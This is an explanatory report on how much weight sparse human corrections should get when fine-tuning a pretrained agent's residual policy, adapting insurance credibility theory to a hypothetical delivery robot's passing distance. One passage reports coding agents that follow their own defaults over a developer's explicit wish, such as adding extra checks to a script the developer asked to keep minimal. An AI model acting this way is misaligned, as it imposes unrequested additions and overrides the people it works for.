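# How much sparse human corrections should override a pretrained agent's behaviour

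## Pretrained policies, human corrections and residual learning

Residual fine-tuning is a way of improving an artificial agent, such as a robot or a coding assistant, after its main training has ended. The original model stays unchanged, and a second, smaller model learns what to add to its behaviour, often from people who watch the agent and occasionally correct it. These corrections are few and vary from person to person, so someone has to decide how much they should override behaviour the agent learned from much more data.

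Insurance actuaries have worked on a similar problem for more than a century. A driver with one accident in two years may be a bad driver or an unlucky one, and the insurer must decide how much weight to give that short record relative to the average for similar drivers. Credibility theory gives the record a credibility weight Z, between 0 and 1, and gives the average the remaining 1 − Z. For a pretrained agent, Z is the weight on the human corrections and 1 − Z is the weight on the agent's existing behaviour.

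*Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a function that maps states of the world to actions, and a reward as the number an agent earns for taking a given action in a given state. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Starting that search from nothing is slow, so many robots start with imitation, in which people operate the robot and a neural network learns to reproduce what they did. The experiments described below typically use 20 to 150 demonstrations per task. This first stage is called pretraining, and it produces the prior policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions before it has learned from any correction. Fine-tuning is any further training that adapts the agent to a particular job.

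The example from here on is a hypothetical delivery robot whose prior policy leaves a gap of 0.6 m when it passes a pedestrian. Nobody minds this in most places, but in one type of corridor people want 1.0 m. Corridors of that type form one context, which is a group of situations treated as alike when counting corrections.

The fault is plausible. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, spent a week in each of two districts of Seoul walking alongside commercial delivery robots. Pedestrians consistently gave way, while the robots rarely did and used a horn or a polite recorded voice to prompt people to clear the path. Cheon and Shin offer this to illustrate a research method and give no counts, but it shows how a robot can keep an inconsiderate habit for a long time because everyone steps aside.

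### What a correction reveals

A correction is any human signal that the agent should have acted differently. It is also an intervention if the person stops the agent or takes control while it is acting. Forms of correction differ considerably in how much information they provide.

A full takeover provides the most information. The person drives the robot past the pedestrian at, say, 1.1 m, and the log records a complete alternative action for every moment. But Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compliant Residual DAgger* that people who take over a robot arm lose all sense of what the policy was about to do, and that the abrupt switch disturbs the arm, so the recording can include movements nobody intended. Their alternative keeps the policy running while the person pushes on a handle attached to the arm, and it records both the policy's command and the push. This produces smoother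 data but discourages very large corrections, so a record of gentle pushes might understate a big fault.

A stop without an explanation shows when a person had had enough, but not whether 0.7 m would have been acceptable or whether distance was the problem at all. The best evidence on this comes from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the AI company's model, Claude, to sort 500,000 human interruptions of its coding agent, Claude Code, by motive. In 32% of cases, the person wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the person had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves, neither of which is a complaint. Counting every stop as an objection to the agent's last action would therefore misread many of them.

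The timing of an intervention is still useful. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) applied a small reward penalty to the three actions before each takeover, most of it to the last. On a simple peg-insertion task, the robot reached 100% success after 8 minutes of training; without the penalty, it reached only 92% after 30 minutes. The moments before an intervention are also more useful than the intervention itself for learning when help is needed. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) trained one detector on states during human corrections and another on the five states just before them. In ten new runs without a human, the second detector fired on all ten and the first never fired, presumably because a correction in progress has already changed the scene.

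Various kinds of advice fall between the takeover and the stop. A suggested action ("pass at one metre") gives the same target as a takeover does at a single moment, but it does not show how the manoeuvre would have turned out. A suggested direction ("more to the left") gives the sign of the error without its size. A preference between two outputs only ranks them, so a pedestrian who prefers a pass at 0.9 m to one at 0.6 m may still find both too close.

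Feedback that is easier to give is needed in larger amounts. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of feedback on a simulated walking robot that had to find its way to a goal. Demonstrations needed 50 to 100 labels, suggested directions needed 350 to 500, and good-or-bad scores needed almost ten times as many as directions. On a billiards task, though, directions did about as well as demonstrations, so the difference varies by task. Programs gave the feedback in these comparisons, and real people would have been less consistent.

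### Adding a correction to a fixed policy

Residual learning fits in one line:

executed action = prior action + learned correction

The residual is a learned correction added to the prior policy, and only the residual changes with training. For the delivery robot, the ideal residual is +0.4 m in the troublesome corridors, since 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and zero elsewhere. When a person takes over, the training target for the residual is the human's action minus the action the prior policy would have taken, as Iavorskaia and colleagues compute it. A takeover at 1.1 m therefore yields a target of +0.5 m. A residual can also be added to a reward or a score instead of an action, which matters for agents that choose words rather than distances.

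Two groups published the idea in December 2018. Silver and colleagues worked in simulation. In one of their tasks, a hand-written policy for pushing a block to a target worked when the block's friction coefficient was 1.0 but pushed the block off the table when the coefficient was 0.18. After a million simulator steps, a residual had learned to fix this, whereas a robot that learned from scratch for just as long never touched the block. They started the residual at zero so that a perfect policy's behaviour would be unchanged at the start of training. They also described a spectrum close to this report's subject, in which the residual is a "corrective term" if the original policy is nearly perfect, and the original policy's outputs are merely "hints" if it is poor.

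The other group, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, had a real robot arm slot a block between two standing blocks. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-built controller and the version with a residual both succeeded in 20 out of 20 attempts. When the standing blocks were tilted, the hand-built controller succeeded in 2 out of 20 and the residual version in 15.

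In both cases the residual was learned from a reward, and engineers had written most of the underlying policies. Both things changed over the next few years. In Schaff and Walter's *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), a human pilot took the place of the fixed policy, and the agent learned the smallest adjustment that would prevent a crash. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021), the fixed policy was itself learned by imitation. In *TRANSIC* (2024), the residual was learned from human corrections, made by an operator who watched a simulation-trained robot work in the real world and stepped in when necessary.

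Current systems use roughly this set-up with larger pretrained models. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes a two-armed robot controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model stays fixed after fine-tuning on 25 demonstrations, and human takeovers update a residual on top of it as the robot works. This kind of training can produce large gains. On a cable-routing task, Iavorskaia and colleagues raised the success rate of a policy built on 20 demonstrations from 46% to 88% with at most 45 minutes of online training. A policy built on 100 demonstrations, with no residual, reached 80%.

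Xu and colleagues give practical reasons for leaving the pretrained policy unchanged. Retraining on everything takes substantial resources, needs the original data, and dilutes 50 correction episodes among the demonstrations. Fine-tuning on the corrections alone can be unstable because they differ so much from the policy's original training data. A residual avoids both difficulties, but it does not settle how strong the correction should be. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) uses a scaling factor to keep the residual from completely overriding the pretrained action, and bases its value on earlier work and trial runs. Iavorskaia and colleagues fill half of every training batch with demonstrations and human interventions so that the rare corrections do not get lost. Choices like the scaling factor and the batch composition effectively set a weight.

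### Why corrections are sparse

According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code interrupt it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. They found interruptions in 4.5% of turns but pushback in 45.7%, mostly in follow-up messages after the agent had finished. Whether corrections to coding agents are sparse therefore depends heavily on whether pushback counts as well as interruptions.

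Even the higher figure provides few corrections relative to the number of actions the agent takes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports an average of about ten agent actions per user message and attributes only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work to the human. One complaint therefore has to cover about ten actions, and the complaints concern many different things.

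A field test of a robot among pedestrians shows the same dilution. In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) drove a research robot 6.73 km around a university campus in Munich and recorded 49 manual takeovers in just under two hours, or about one every 137 m. Of these, 27 happened on pavements, where the robot could not detect steps going down and sometimes tried to drive off the edge. Only two happened indoors, in nearly 18 minutes. The record therefore offers at most two data points on how much room people want in a corridor, and neither takeover was necessarily about distance. The robot ran a planning algorithm and had no pretrained policy to correct, so the takeover rate may not carry over to pretrained agents, but their correction counts very likely also shrink sharply when split by context.

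Corrections also take effort, and people often have an easier option. The pedestrians in Seoul, for example, stepped aside instead. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They note that a developer who silently discards the agent's output, or fixes the code by hand, leaves no trace of this in the chat log.

### Obeying now and generalising later

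Suppose four people in the troublesome corridor take over the robot and steer it past them at 0.9, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.0 m. The average, 1.0 m, is exactly what people there want, but nobody can tell that from the first correction or the second. If corrections have almost no weight, the robot keeps passing at 0.6 m, and this fault is an inherited flaw, meaning one that remains after the corrections. If only the latest correction counts, the robot passes at 0.9 m, then 1.3, then 0.8, so nobody can predict its distance and it is never right for long. In a narrow corridor, passing at 1.3 m may also put it into the wall.

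Coding agents show a failure similar to the first. Tang and colleagues describe agents that follow their defaults over a developer's explicit wish, for instance by adding extra checks to a script that the developer had asked them to keep minimal. Clear cases make up about 5% of the episodes in which an agent broke a developer's stated rule. They attribute most of the others to a failure to follow instructions.

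That last distinction matters because "how much should a correction count" can mean two things. The first is whether the agent should obey the correction now. When an operator takes the controls in the experiments of Iavorskaia and colleagues, the robot executes the operator's action exactly, rather than a compromise between 1.1 m and 0.6 m. Obeying the operator now doesn't settle the second question, which is what the robot should do later, in the same corridor or a similar one, with nobody at the controls.

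In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, people added small corrections to a robot's movements during eight to ten runs of each task. One version of the robot then learned to copy those corrections. Another used them only to learn when to step in and which directions of movement to explore, and learned which movements to make from a reward for completing the task. On tray stacking, the uncorrected policy succeeded in 7 trials out of 12, the copying version in 3 and the reward-driven version in 12. With so few trials, the drop from 7 to 3 could easily be chance, but the gap between 3 and 12 is unlikely to be. Singh and colleagues' explanation is that a person picks a correction to rescue the situation at hand, and the same movement made later from a slightly different position may knock something over.

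Copying can help. When Iavorskaia and colleagues removed the part of their training that imitates human actions, success on the simple peg task fell from 100% to 20%. But their robot also learned from a reward and kept receiving new corrections as its behaviour changed. The copying robot in the tray experiment had only a fixed batch of corrections and no reward to check them against. Corrections seem to help when they are one source of evidence among several, and to mislead when the later policy has little else to learn from. Xu and colleagues also warn that a residual trained on corrections alone can extrapolate badly to states where nobody gave any. The delivery robot, for example, could leave an extra 0.4 m of clearance in corridors where 0.6 m was fine.

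The credibility weight applies only to the second question. A robot with a weight of 0.1 for some type of corridor should still hand over the controls as soon as a person reaches for them. After the person lets go, the low weight affects how much room the robot leaves the next pedestrian in that type of corridor.

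## The credibility formula

Insurers call the average cost of covering similar customers the class rate, and a customer's own claims record rarely matches it. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, describe a population in which the average driver has one accident every five years, or 0.2 a year. One driver from this population has three accidents in five years, or 0.6 a year. With a credibility weight of Z on the driver's own record, the estimate of the future rate lies between the two:

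estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class rate

American actuaries first studied how to choose Z for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work. Mowbray's *How Extensive a Payroll Exposure Is Necessary* (1914) calculated how much experience an insurer needs before it can rely on that experience alone. Whitney's *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918) looked for the right balance between a single machine shop's accident record and the average for all machine shops. Whitney's formula has the form that actuaries still use, but he derived it by assuming bell-shaped distributions and left its constant to judgment. Bühlmann's *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967) derived the same form without assuming any particular distribution. In 1970, Bühlmann and Straub extended it to customers whose records cover different amounts of exposure, such as a haulier with ten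 trucks one year and fifteen the next.

### Limited fluctuation credibility

Mowbray's approach became known as limited fluctuation credibility. He called a premium dependable if it had a high probability of lying within a chosen distance of the true one. He found that for a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true premium, an insurer had to observe 4,605 workers to set a rate for temporary disability, but 448,264 to set one for fatal accidents. Each group would produce about 250 to 270 accidents of the relevant kind. Actuaries usually state the standard in claims because the number of claims matters far more than the number of people.

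The most common standard is 1,082 claims. If claims happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is n, the standard deviation is √n. For large n the distribution is close to a bell curve, where 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. The insurer wants that range to be no wider than 5% of the mean on either side, so:

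1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n

√n = 1.645 / 0.05 = 32.9

n = 32.9² ≈ 1,082

A record with at least this many claims has full credibility (Z = 1), so the insurer disregards the class rate. The 90% and the 5% are conventions, and Longley-Cook's *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (1962) calls both arbitrary. Using 99% and 2.5% would raise the standard to more than 10,600 claims, and Longley-Cook warned that a very high standard makes premiums slow to respond when conditions change.

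Smaller records get a weight of Z = √(n / 1,082), so a record of 300 claims gets 0.53. The square root keeps random variation in the final estimate at the level the insurer accepted for a full record. The average of a record one quarter of the full size varies twice as much, so a weight of one half cancels the increase.

The same reasoning works for distances. Suppose people's corrections to the delivery robot have a standard deviation of 0.4 m around a mean of 1.0 m. For a 90% chance that their average is within 5 cm of the true mean, the robot needs (1.645 × 0.4 / 0.05)², or about 173 corrections. Four corrections then get a weight of √(4 / 173) = 0.15, so if they average 1.0 m, the distance the robot keeps increases from 0.6 m to only 0.66 m.

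That answer would be the same whether the 0.6 m came from a careful study of thousands of corridors or from a guess, because the calculation doesn't depend on the quality of the prior. Philbrick's *An Examination of Credibility Concepts* (1981) points out that Longley-Cook says credibility has meaning only relative to the value of prior knowledge, then gives a formula for full credibility that leaves prior knowledge out. In *Limited-Fluctuation Credibility under Uncertain Priors*, Baron, Ye and Chattopadhyay (2021) object that the rule assumes the prior has no error, so the prior gets by default whatever weight the record lacks. They allow for error in the prior and require both sources to stay within a tolerance. Sometimes no value of Z meets this requirement because both sources are too unreliable. That may be the correct result for a robot with a doubtful prior policy and two corrections,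 but the robot must still choose a distance at which to pass the pedestrian.

### Minimising the expected error

Bühlmann's method uses two variances to find the Z that makes the estimate as accurate as possible on average. The correction noise, s², is the variance of single corrections around what people want in one context. It is large if people steer very differently in the same corridor, or if one person's steering varies from day to day. The prior error variance, τ², measures how much the prior policy's behaviour differs from the wanted behaviour across contexts. It is small if the prior policy is nearly right everywhere.

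Mahler and Dean illustrate the two variances with a collection of 100 dice, of which 60 have four sides, 30 have six and 10 have eight. A friend picks one at random, rolls it out of sight and reports the number, and you predict the next roll of the same die. Rolls of any one die vary by chance, with an average variance of 2.15 across the collection. The three types of dice also have different means (2.5, 3.5 and 4.5), but the variance of those means across the collection is only 0.45. The result of one roll therefore depends mostly on chance and should change the prediction only a little.

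To find out how much, let w be the distance people want on average in some context, p the prior policy's distance, and x̄ the average of n corrections. The estimate is Zx̄ + (1 − Z)p. Its error has two parts:

estimate − w = Z(x̄ − w) + (1 − Z)(p − w)

Now square the error and average it over many contexts and many possible sets of corrections. The average of (x̄ − w)² is s²/n, because independent errors partly cancel. The average of (p − w)² is τ², provided the prior policy is right on average. The product of the two parts averages to zero, because the errors in the corrections average to zero whatever people want in that context. This leaves:

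expected squared error = Z² × s²/n + (1 − Z)² × τ²

The first term is the cost of relying on noisy corrections and grows with Z. The second is the cost of relying on an imperfect prior policy and shrinks with Z. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to Z is zero:

2Z × s²/n − 2(1 − Z) × τ² = 0

Z = τ² / (τ² + s²/n) = n / (n + k), where k = s²/τ²

The credibility constant k is the number of corrections at which Z reaches one half, so the prior policy counts for as much as k corrections. For the dice, k is 2.15 / 0.45, or about 4.8, so a single roll gets a weight of 0.17. Z approaches 1 as corrections accumulate but never reaches it, whereas the older rule discards the prior after a fixed number of corrections.

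Bühlmann started from a more general estimate, a + bx̄, without requiring the weights to add up to one. He found that the best a is 1 − b times the overall mean, so the weights add up to one anyway. His proof uses only means and variances, so it holds for lopsided distributions as well as bell-shaped ones.

Dean (2005), in *Topics in Credibility Theory*, gives a shorter derivation of the formula. A standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, so the more precise one counts for more. The average of the corrections has variance s²/n, so its weight is n/s². The prior policy's weight is 1/τ². Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives n / (n + s²/τ²), which is the same Z.

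The formula is also the exact Bayesian answer when both kinds of variation are normal, meaning bell-shaped. Suppose the wanted distance w varies across contexts around p with variance τ², and corrections vary around w with variance s². Bayes' theorem says that the probability of each possible w, given the corrections, is proportional to the product of two bell curves:

exp(−(w − p)² / 2τ²) × exp(−n(x̄ − w)² / 2s²)

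The product is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak, where (p − w)/τ² + n(x̄ − w)/s² = 0. Solving for w gives Zx̄ + (1 − Z)p with the same Z as before. Whitney derived the formula in essentially this way in 1918. The textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* shows that the formula also matches the Bayesian answer exactly in two standard models for counts, one for successes in repeated trials and one for claims per year.

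In other cases the formula is only the best straight-line approximation to the Bayesian answer, and the approximation can be poor. Philbrick imagines four marksmen who aim at different points on a target. One of them fires once, and we have to predict where his next shot will land without knowing who he is. If the four aiming points are very far apart, Z is close to 1, and the formula predicts that the next shot will land almost where the first one did. A full Bayesian calculation makes a better prediction by identifying who fired and using that marksman's aiming point. Corrections could have a similar structure. If people in any given corridor want either 0.6 m or 1.2 m, the formula will often give a distance that nobody wants.

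### The weight for the delivery robot

Suppose individual corrections to the delivery robot have a standard deviation of s = 0.4 m, and the distance people want typically differs from the prior policy's by τ = 0.2 m. Then k = 0.16 / 0.04 = 4. The table shows the result in the troublesome corridors if the corrections there average exactly 1.0 m, the distance people want.

| Corrections (n) | Weight on corrections (Z) | Clearance | Remaining flaw |
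|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 m | 0.40 m |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 m | 0.32 m |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.80 m | 0.20 m |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.92 m | 0.08 m |
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.96 m | 0.04 m |

The first few corrections have the largest effect. Four of them remove half of the flaw, but reducing it from 4 cm to 1 cm would take 120 corrections. The limited fluctuation rule is much slower at this stage, with a weight of only 0.46 after 36 corrections.

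Real corrections vary. After each of the four takeovers described earlier, at 0.9, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.0 m, a robot with k = 4 would pass at 0.66, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.80 m respectively. The 1.3 m takeover increases the passing distance, but not by enough to send the robot into a wall.

The robot still passes 20 cm too close after four people have corrected it because the formula minimises the average error over all contexts, and most contexts have smaller faults than this one. After four corrections, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 20 cm for either the prior policy or the corrections alone, and 14 cm when they are combined with Z = 0.5. Someone who knew that the prior policy was off by 0.4 m here would replace τ² with 0.4² and get k = 1, so four corrections would have a weight of 0.8. Without that information, using 0.8 everywhere would make the robot follow a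 lot of noise in corridors where 0.6 m was about right.

The values of s and τ are invented for this example, and developers would have to estimate them. Dean notes that Z is optimal only with the true variances, but that a reasonable estimate usually does about as well as a precise one. In the robot example, if k were really 4 and the developers used 8, the typical error after four corrections would rise only from 14 cm to 15 cm.

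### From policyholders to contexts

The insurance terms translate as follows.

| Insurance | Correcting an agent |
|---|---|
| Policyholder | Context, such as one type of corridor |
| Class rate | The prior policy's action |
| Policyholder's claims record | Corrections made in that context |
| Exposure, such as years insured | Supervised behaviour from which corrections could have come |
| Expected value of the process variance | Correction noise, s² |
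| Variance of the hypothetical means | Prior error variance, τ² |
| Adjusted premium | The agent's action after learning |
| Adjusted premium minus class rate | The residual |

The last row connects the formula to residual learning. Subtracting the prior policy's action from the estimate leaves Z(x̄ − p), so the residual should be Z times the average difference between the human's action and the prior policy's. After four corrections, that is 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.2 m. A residual trained to reproduce the corrections exactly would be +0.4 m, which is equivalent to setting Z = 1.

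In insurance, the variance of the hypothetical means, τ², measures how much customers differ from the average of their class, and every customer in the class has the same starting rate. A prior policy, however, already behaves differently in different places, and may leave 0.6 m in a corridor and 1.5 m in a square. Only the gap between what people want and what the prior policy does should therefore count towards τ². Using the total variation in what people want would make τ² too large and give the corrections too much weight.

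Padayachy, Richman and colleagues (2025) write in *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* that the connection between credibility and machine learning has had little attention. They describe the credibility formula as a special case of meta-learning, in which a model uses experience from many tasks to adapt quickly to a new one. They built a similar weighting into a neural network, which improved its predictions of French motor insurance claims. This suggests the formula and modern networks are compatible, but because the experiment used insurance claims, it gives no evidence about whether human corrections satisfy the formula's assumptions.

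### Where the assumptions may fail

The s²/n term in the derivation assumes that corrections are independent. One operator who makes ten corrections in an afternoon may make the same misjudgement in all of them, and a ten-second takeover with hundreds of logged actions is still roughly one correction. If the errors of any two corrections have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is s²(1 + 0.5(n − 1))/n, so 36 corrections count as about two independent ones and Z should be 0.33 instead of 0.9. Dean describes the same problem in insurance, where a big customer often varies more than a collection of small independent ones would, and so should get less credibility than the formula gives. Bühlmann remarked that independence is easy to drop, since some other function of n can replace s²/n. It is harder to find out how strongly the corrections are related.

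Bühlmann also assumed "homogeneity in time", which here means that people in a context keep wanting the same thing. Dean calls this a major assumption that is easily violated, for example when a young driver improves with experience. People may likewise want less room once they are used to the robot. Suppose 36 corrections average 1.0 m, then people's preference falls to 0.7 m and another 36 corrections average that. The formula weights all 72 equally and sets the clearance at 0.84 m, with most of the error now coming from the old corrections. Mowbray warned in 1914 that a dependable rate stays dependable only while conditions remain the same.

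A prior policy is also less likely than a class rate to be right on average. An insurer calculates the class rate from the claims of the customers in the class, so some customers are above it and some below, although Whitney worried that many rates rested on thin data supplemented by judgment. A prior policy's errors may not average out in this way, because it learned from demonstrators who may all have driven too close to pedestrians. If it passes 0.2 m too close in the average context, the robot will still pass 0.1 m too close on average after four corrections in each context. Bühlmann's more general derivation implies that the weight 1 − Z should go to the average of what people want instead of to the prior policy's action. In practice, developers would add 0.2 m to the policy's passing distance everywhere and then use the formula for the differences that remain.

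A single context can also be far from the average even if the prior policy has no overall bias. In an example by Baron and colleagues, no weight met their tolerances once a customer's true mean was two prior standard deviations from the expected one. The troublesome corridors are that far out, since 0.4 m is twice τ. Baron's tolerances concern insurance losses, so the threshold doesn't carry over, but the formula still performs worst in the contexts with the largest faults.

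Dean points out that squared error counts an error of 2.00 in an insurance rate the same whether the correct rate is 100.00 or 0.10, and suggests working with logarithms so that percentage errors count instead. A more serious problem for the robot is that passing 0.2 m too close counts the same as passing 0.2 m too far away. If one is much worse than the other, the best distance is no longer the average of what people want, and even a single correction may justify a large change. Squared error is also suitable only when a compromise makes sense. If half of the corrections steer the robot to the left of a pedestrian and half to the right, their average steers it straight at the pedestrian.

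Bühlmann did not think squared error was a sufficient justification. He offered another, which he credited to Paul Thyrion, that customers with identical records should, as a group, pay premiums that cover their own costs. For the robot, this would mean that across all contexts with the same record of corrections, the average clearance should match the average that people in those contexts want. This condition leads to the same Bayesian average that the formula approximates, and developers could check whether it holds on new data. The error could still be large for a pedestrian in a particular context, because the condition only constrains the group average.

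Finally, developers have to choose the contexts without looking at the corrections. Suppose the prior policy has no fault, and corrections from 16 people scatter around 0.6 m with s = 0.4 m. The four largest will average about 1.08 m by chance. If an engineer notices that those four came from corridors with handrails and makes such corridors a separate context, the formula gives Z = 0.5 and the robot starts passing at 0.84 m there for no good reason. Defining the contexts before collecting the corrections prevents this.

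It does not prevent a similar selection within each context. People who are happy with 0.6 m usually leave the controls alone, so most corrections come from people who want something else. The average of those corrections may therefore exaggerate the fault. Insurers largely avoid this problem because they record a year without a claim as a zero, while a log of corrections has no entry for a pedestrian who didn't mind.

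## Estimating the weight from a record of corrections

Developers can estimate s and τ from a real log of corrections instead of using the values invented for the delivery robot. They divide the robot's surroundings into contexts, decide what counts as one unit of experience, and record each correction as a difference from what the prior policy would have done. Then they compare how much corrections vary within a context with how much the average correction varies between contexts.

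### Choosing the contexts

A context has to be broad enough to collect several corrections, but narrow enough that people want roughly the same thing throughout it. If every context contains a single correction, developers cannot estimate s², because there is no variation within contexts. If all corridors form one context, developers cannot estimate τ², and real differences between corridors look like noise in the corrections. Even a coarse division by type of place left the Munich campus robot with only two takeovers indoors.

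Life insurers have the same difficulty when they group employers by industry. van Rijn, Weber and Merz (2026), in *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating*, used a European insurer's records covering 84 economic sectors and 327,000 to 397,000 insured people a year. Deaths at working age are rare, so a small sector may have none. Standard clustering algorithms such as k-means, which group similar figures, tend to place such a sector in the best risk group, and a single death can then move it to the worst.

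To solve this, they apply the credibility formula before grouping. This pulls the small sectors towards the overall average, so k-means no longer treats them as extreme. They then apply the formula again to the five resulting groups. With this method, sectors' rates changed by an average of 7.2% a year, compared with 14.5% for k-means on the raw figures and 16.6% for a version that set outliers aside first. These figures don't show that the new groups predict deaths better, because a rate that ignored all new data would also be stable. The advantage was also less consistent with seven groups than with five.

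Developers could do the same for the robot by starting with many narrow corridor types, calculating a weighted estimate for each, and merging types with similar estimates. This departs from the rule of defining contexts before looking at the corrections, so they should estimate τ² from the original corridor types or from corrections that arrive after the merge.

### Recording exposure and offsets

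Dean lists payroll, employees and insured vehicles among insurers' usual units of exposure. The Bühlmann–Straub version of the formula assumes that doubling the exposure halves the variance of the average. For a robot, counting whole takeovers fits this assumption better than counting logged actions, especially if different people make the takeovers.

Insurers' units of exposure are imperfect too. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, studied 96 US commercial vehicle insurers and measured their exposure in premiums. Doubling the premiums reduced the variance by only about a third. When this happens, the standard formula gives large records too much credibility relative to small ones.

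The calculations here concern the size of corrections, so each takeover counts as one observation. Developers should also log every supervised pass without a correction, because they will need the number of these passes to interpret the times when nobody intervened.

For each takeover, the log should contain the offset, which is the human's action minus the prior policy's and is also the residual's training target. Offsets make different situations comparable, since the prior policy may leave 0.6 m in some places and 0.8 m in others within the same context. Ohlsson (2006), in *Credibility estimators in multiplicative models*, does something similar for car insurance. Sweden had about 2,500 car models, most with too few claims to support their own rate, and people of all ages drive the same model. Ohlsson therefore divides each model's claims by the number expected from the drivers' ages,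 mileage and other ordinary factors, and applies the credibility formula to the ratio.

Ohlsson estimates ordinary rates and car-model effects from the same claims, so he has to re-estimate each in turn, usually three to five times, until the estimates stop changing. A fixed prior policy doesn't need re-estimating. But the robot has to keep computing what that policy would have done, even while a person is controlling it and after it has started to apply a residual, because each offset is the difference from the prior policy's action. If the prior policy would pass at 0.6 m, the robot already passes at 0.9 m, and someone moves it to 1.0 m, the offset is +0.4 m, not +0.1 m.

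### Estimating the two variances

Suppose the log contains four corrections in each of three contexts.

| Context | Offsets (m) | Average (m) | Variance (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| B | −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.027 |

Dean and the Actuarial Community's *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook, gives the same estimators for this situation. Actuaries call them nonparametric because the estimators don't require any particular distribution.

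The estimate of s² is the average variance within contexts. In context A, the offsets differ from their average by −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.08. We divide this by 3 instead of 4 because the average comes from the same four offsets, which gives 0.027. The other two contexts give the same value, so s² = 0.027.

The estimate of τ² starts from the variance of the three context averages around their own mean of 0.3:

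variance of the averages = (0² + 0.3² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.09

This is too large, because the averages would differ a little by chance even if people wanted the same thing everywhere. The noise in an average of four corrections has variance s²/4, so:

τ² = 0.09 − 0.027 / 4 = 0.083

k = 0.027 / 0.083 = 0.32

Z = 4 / (4 + 0.32) = 0.93

Corrections get a high weight here because people agree closely within each context while the contexts differ widely. Even a single correction would have a weight of 0.76. If developers had treated all 12 corrections as one context, the variance within it would have been 0.087, more than three times as large. The robot would also have added 0.3 m everywhere, which, judging by the average corrections, is 0.3 m too much in B and 0.3 m too little in C.

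Real contexts rarely have equal numbers of corrections. For R contexts with nᵢ corrections each, N corrections in total, context averages x̄ᵢ and an overall average x̄, the estimators become:

s² = (sum of squared deviations within contexts) / (N − R)

τ² = [Σ nᵢ(x̄ᵢ − x̄)² − (R − 1)s²] / (N − Σ nᵢ²/N)

If context C had only the offsets 0.4 and 0.8, s² would be 0.24 / 7 = 0.034. The overall average would be 0.24 m and τ² would be (0.504 − 0.069) / 6.4 = 0.068. k would then be about 0.5, so A and B would get a weight of 0.89 and C would get 0.80.

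A developer may also want to estimate how often people intervene in each context. If interventions follow a Poisson distribution, their variance equals their mean, so the average count is also an estimate of s². This helps when there are too few periods to measure the variance directly, but the assumption can change the weight a lot. In an example from the Actuarial Community, one policyholder has 0, 1 and 0 claims in three years and another has 2, 1 and 2. The nonparametric method gives Z = 0.88, while the Poisson assumption gives 0.63.

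### Poor and negative estimates

The log contains 12 corrections, but the estimate of τ² depends mainly on three averages. If those averages are normally distributed, a 90% confidence interval for their variance runs from 0.03 to 1.75. Even if s² is treated as exact, k could then be anywhere from 0.015 to 1.1. The weight after four corrections would be between 0.78 and almost 1, which may be precise enough, but after one correction it would be between 0.47 and 0.98.

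Dean notes that the estimated Z is biased even though the estimators of s² and τ² are unbiased. The bias can be large with few contexts. For the robot's earlier values of s = 0.4 m and τ = 0.2 m, the right weight after four corrections is 0.5. Estimated from three contexts with four corrections each and normally distributed errors, the weight would average only about 0.36.

Much of that shortfall comes from cases in which the estimate of τ² is negative. In an example adapted from the Actuarial Community, one context has offsets of 0.3, 0 and 0 m and another has 0.3, 0 and 0.3 m. The averages are 0.1 and 0.2 m, with a variance of 0.005. But s² is 0.03, so noise alone should produce a variance of 0.03 / 3 = 0.01, and the estimate of τ² is 0.005 − 0.01 = −0.005.

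The Actuarial Community concludes that the method can't supply a weight in such cases. Dean says the usual practice is to set τ² to zero, which makes Z zero as well. That is reasonable if all the weight then goes to the average offset of all contexts, since the robot adds 0.15 m in both places. If it goes to the unchanged prior policy instead, the robot ignores all six corrections.

A negative estimate is also weak evidence that contexts are alike. With the robot's earlier values and three contexts of four corrections each, the estimate would be negative about 38% of the time even though the contexts really differ. With 30 contexts, this would happen about 2% of the time. Developers with only a few contexts would do better to take k from a similar robot or site, if they have one.

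Dean also mentions choosing k by judgment or using the value that would have predicted best in the past. Mahler (1986) found in *An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* that the older limited fluctuation rule comes closest to minimising the expected error when its standard for full credibility is about eight times k. By this rule of thumb, a developer willing to disregard the prior policy after 80 corrections is implicitly using a k of about 10.

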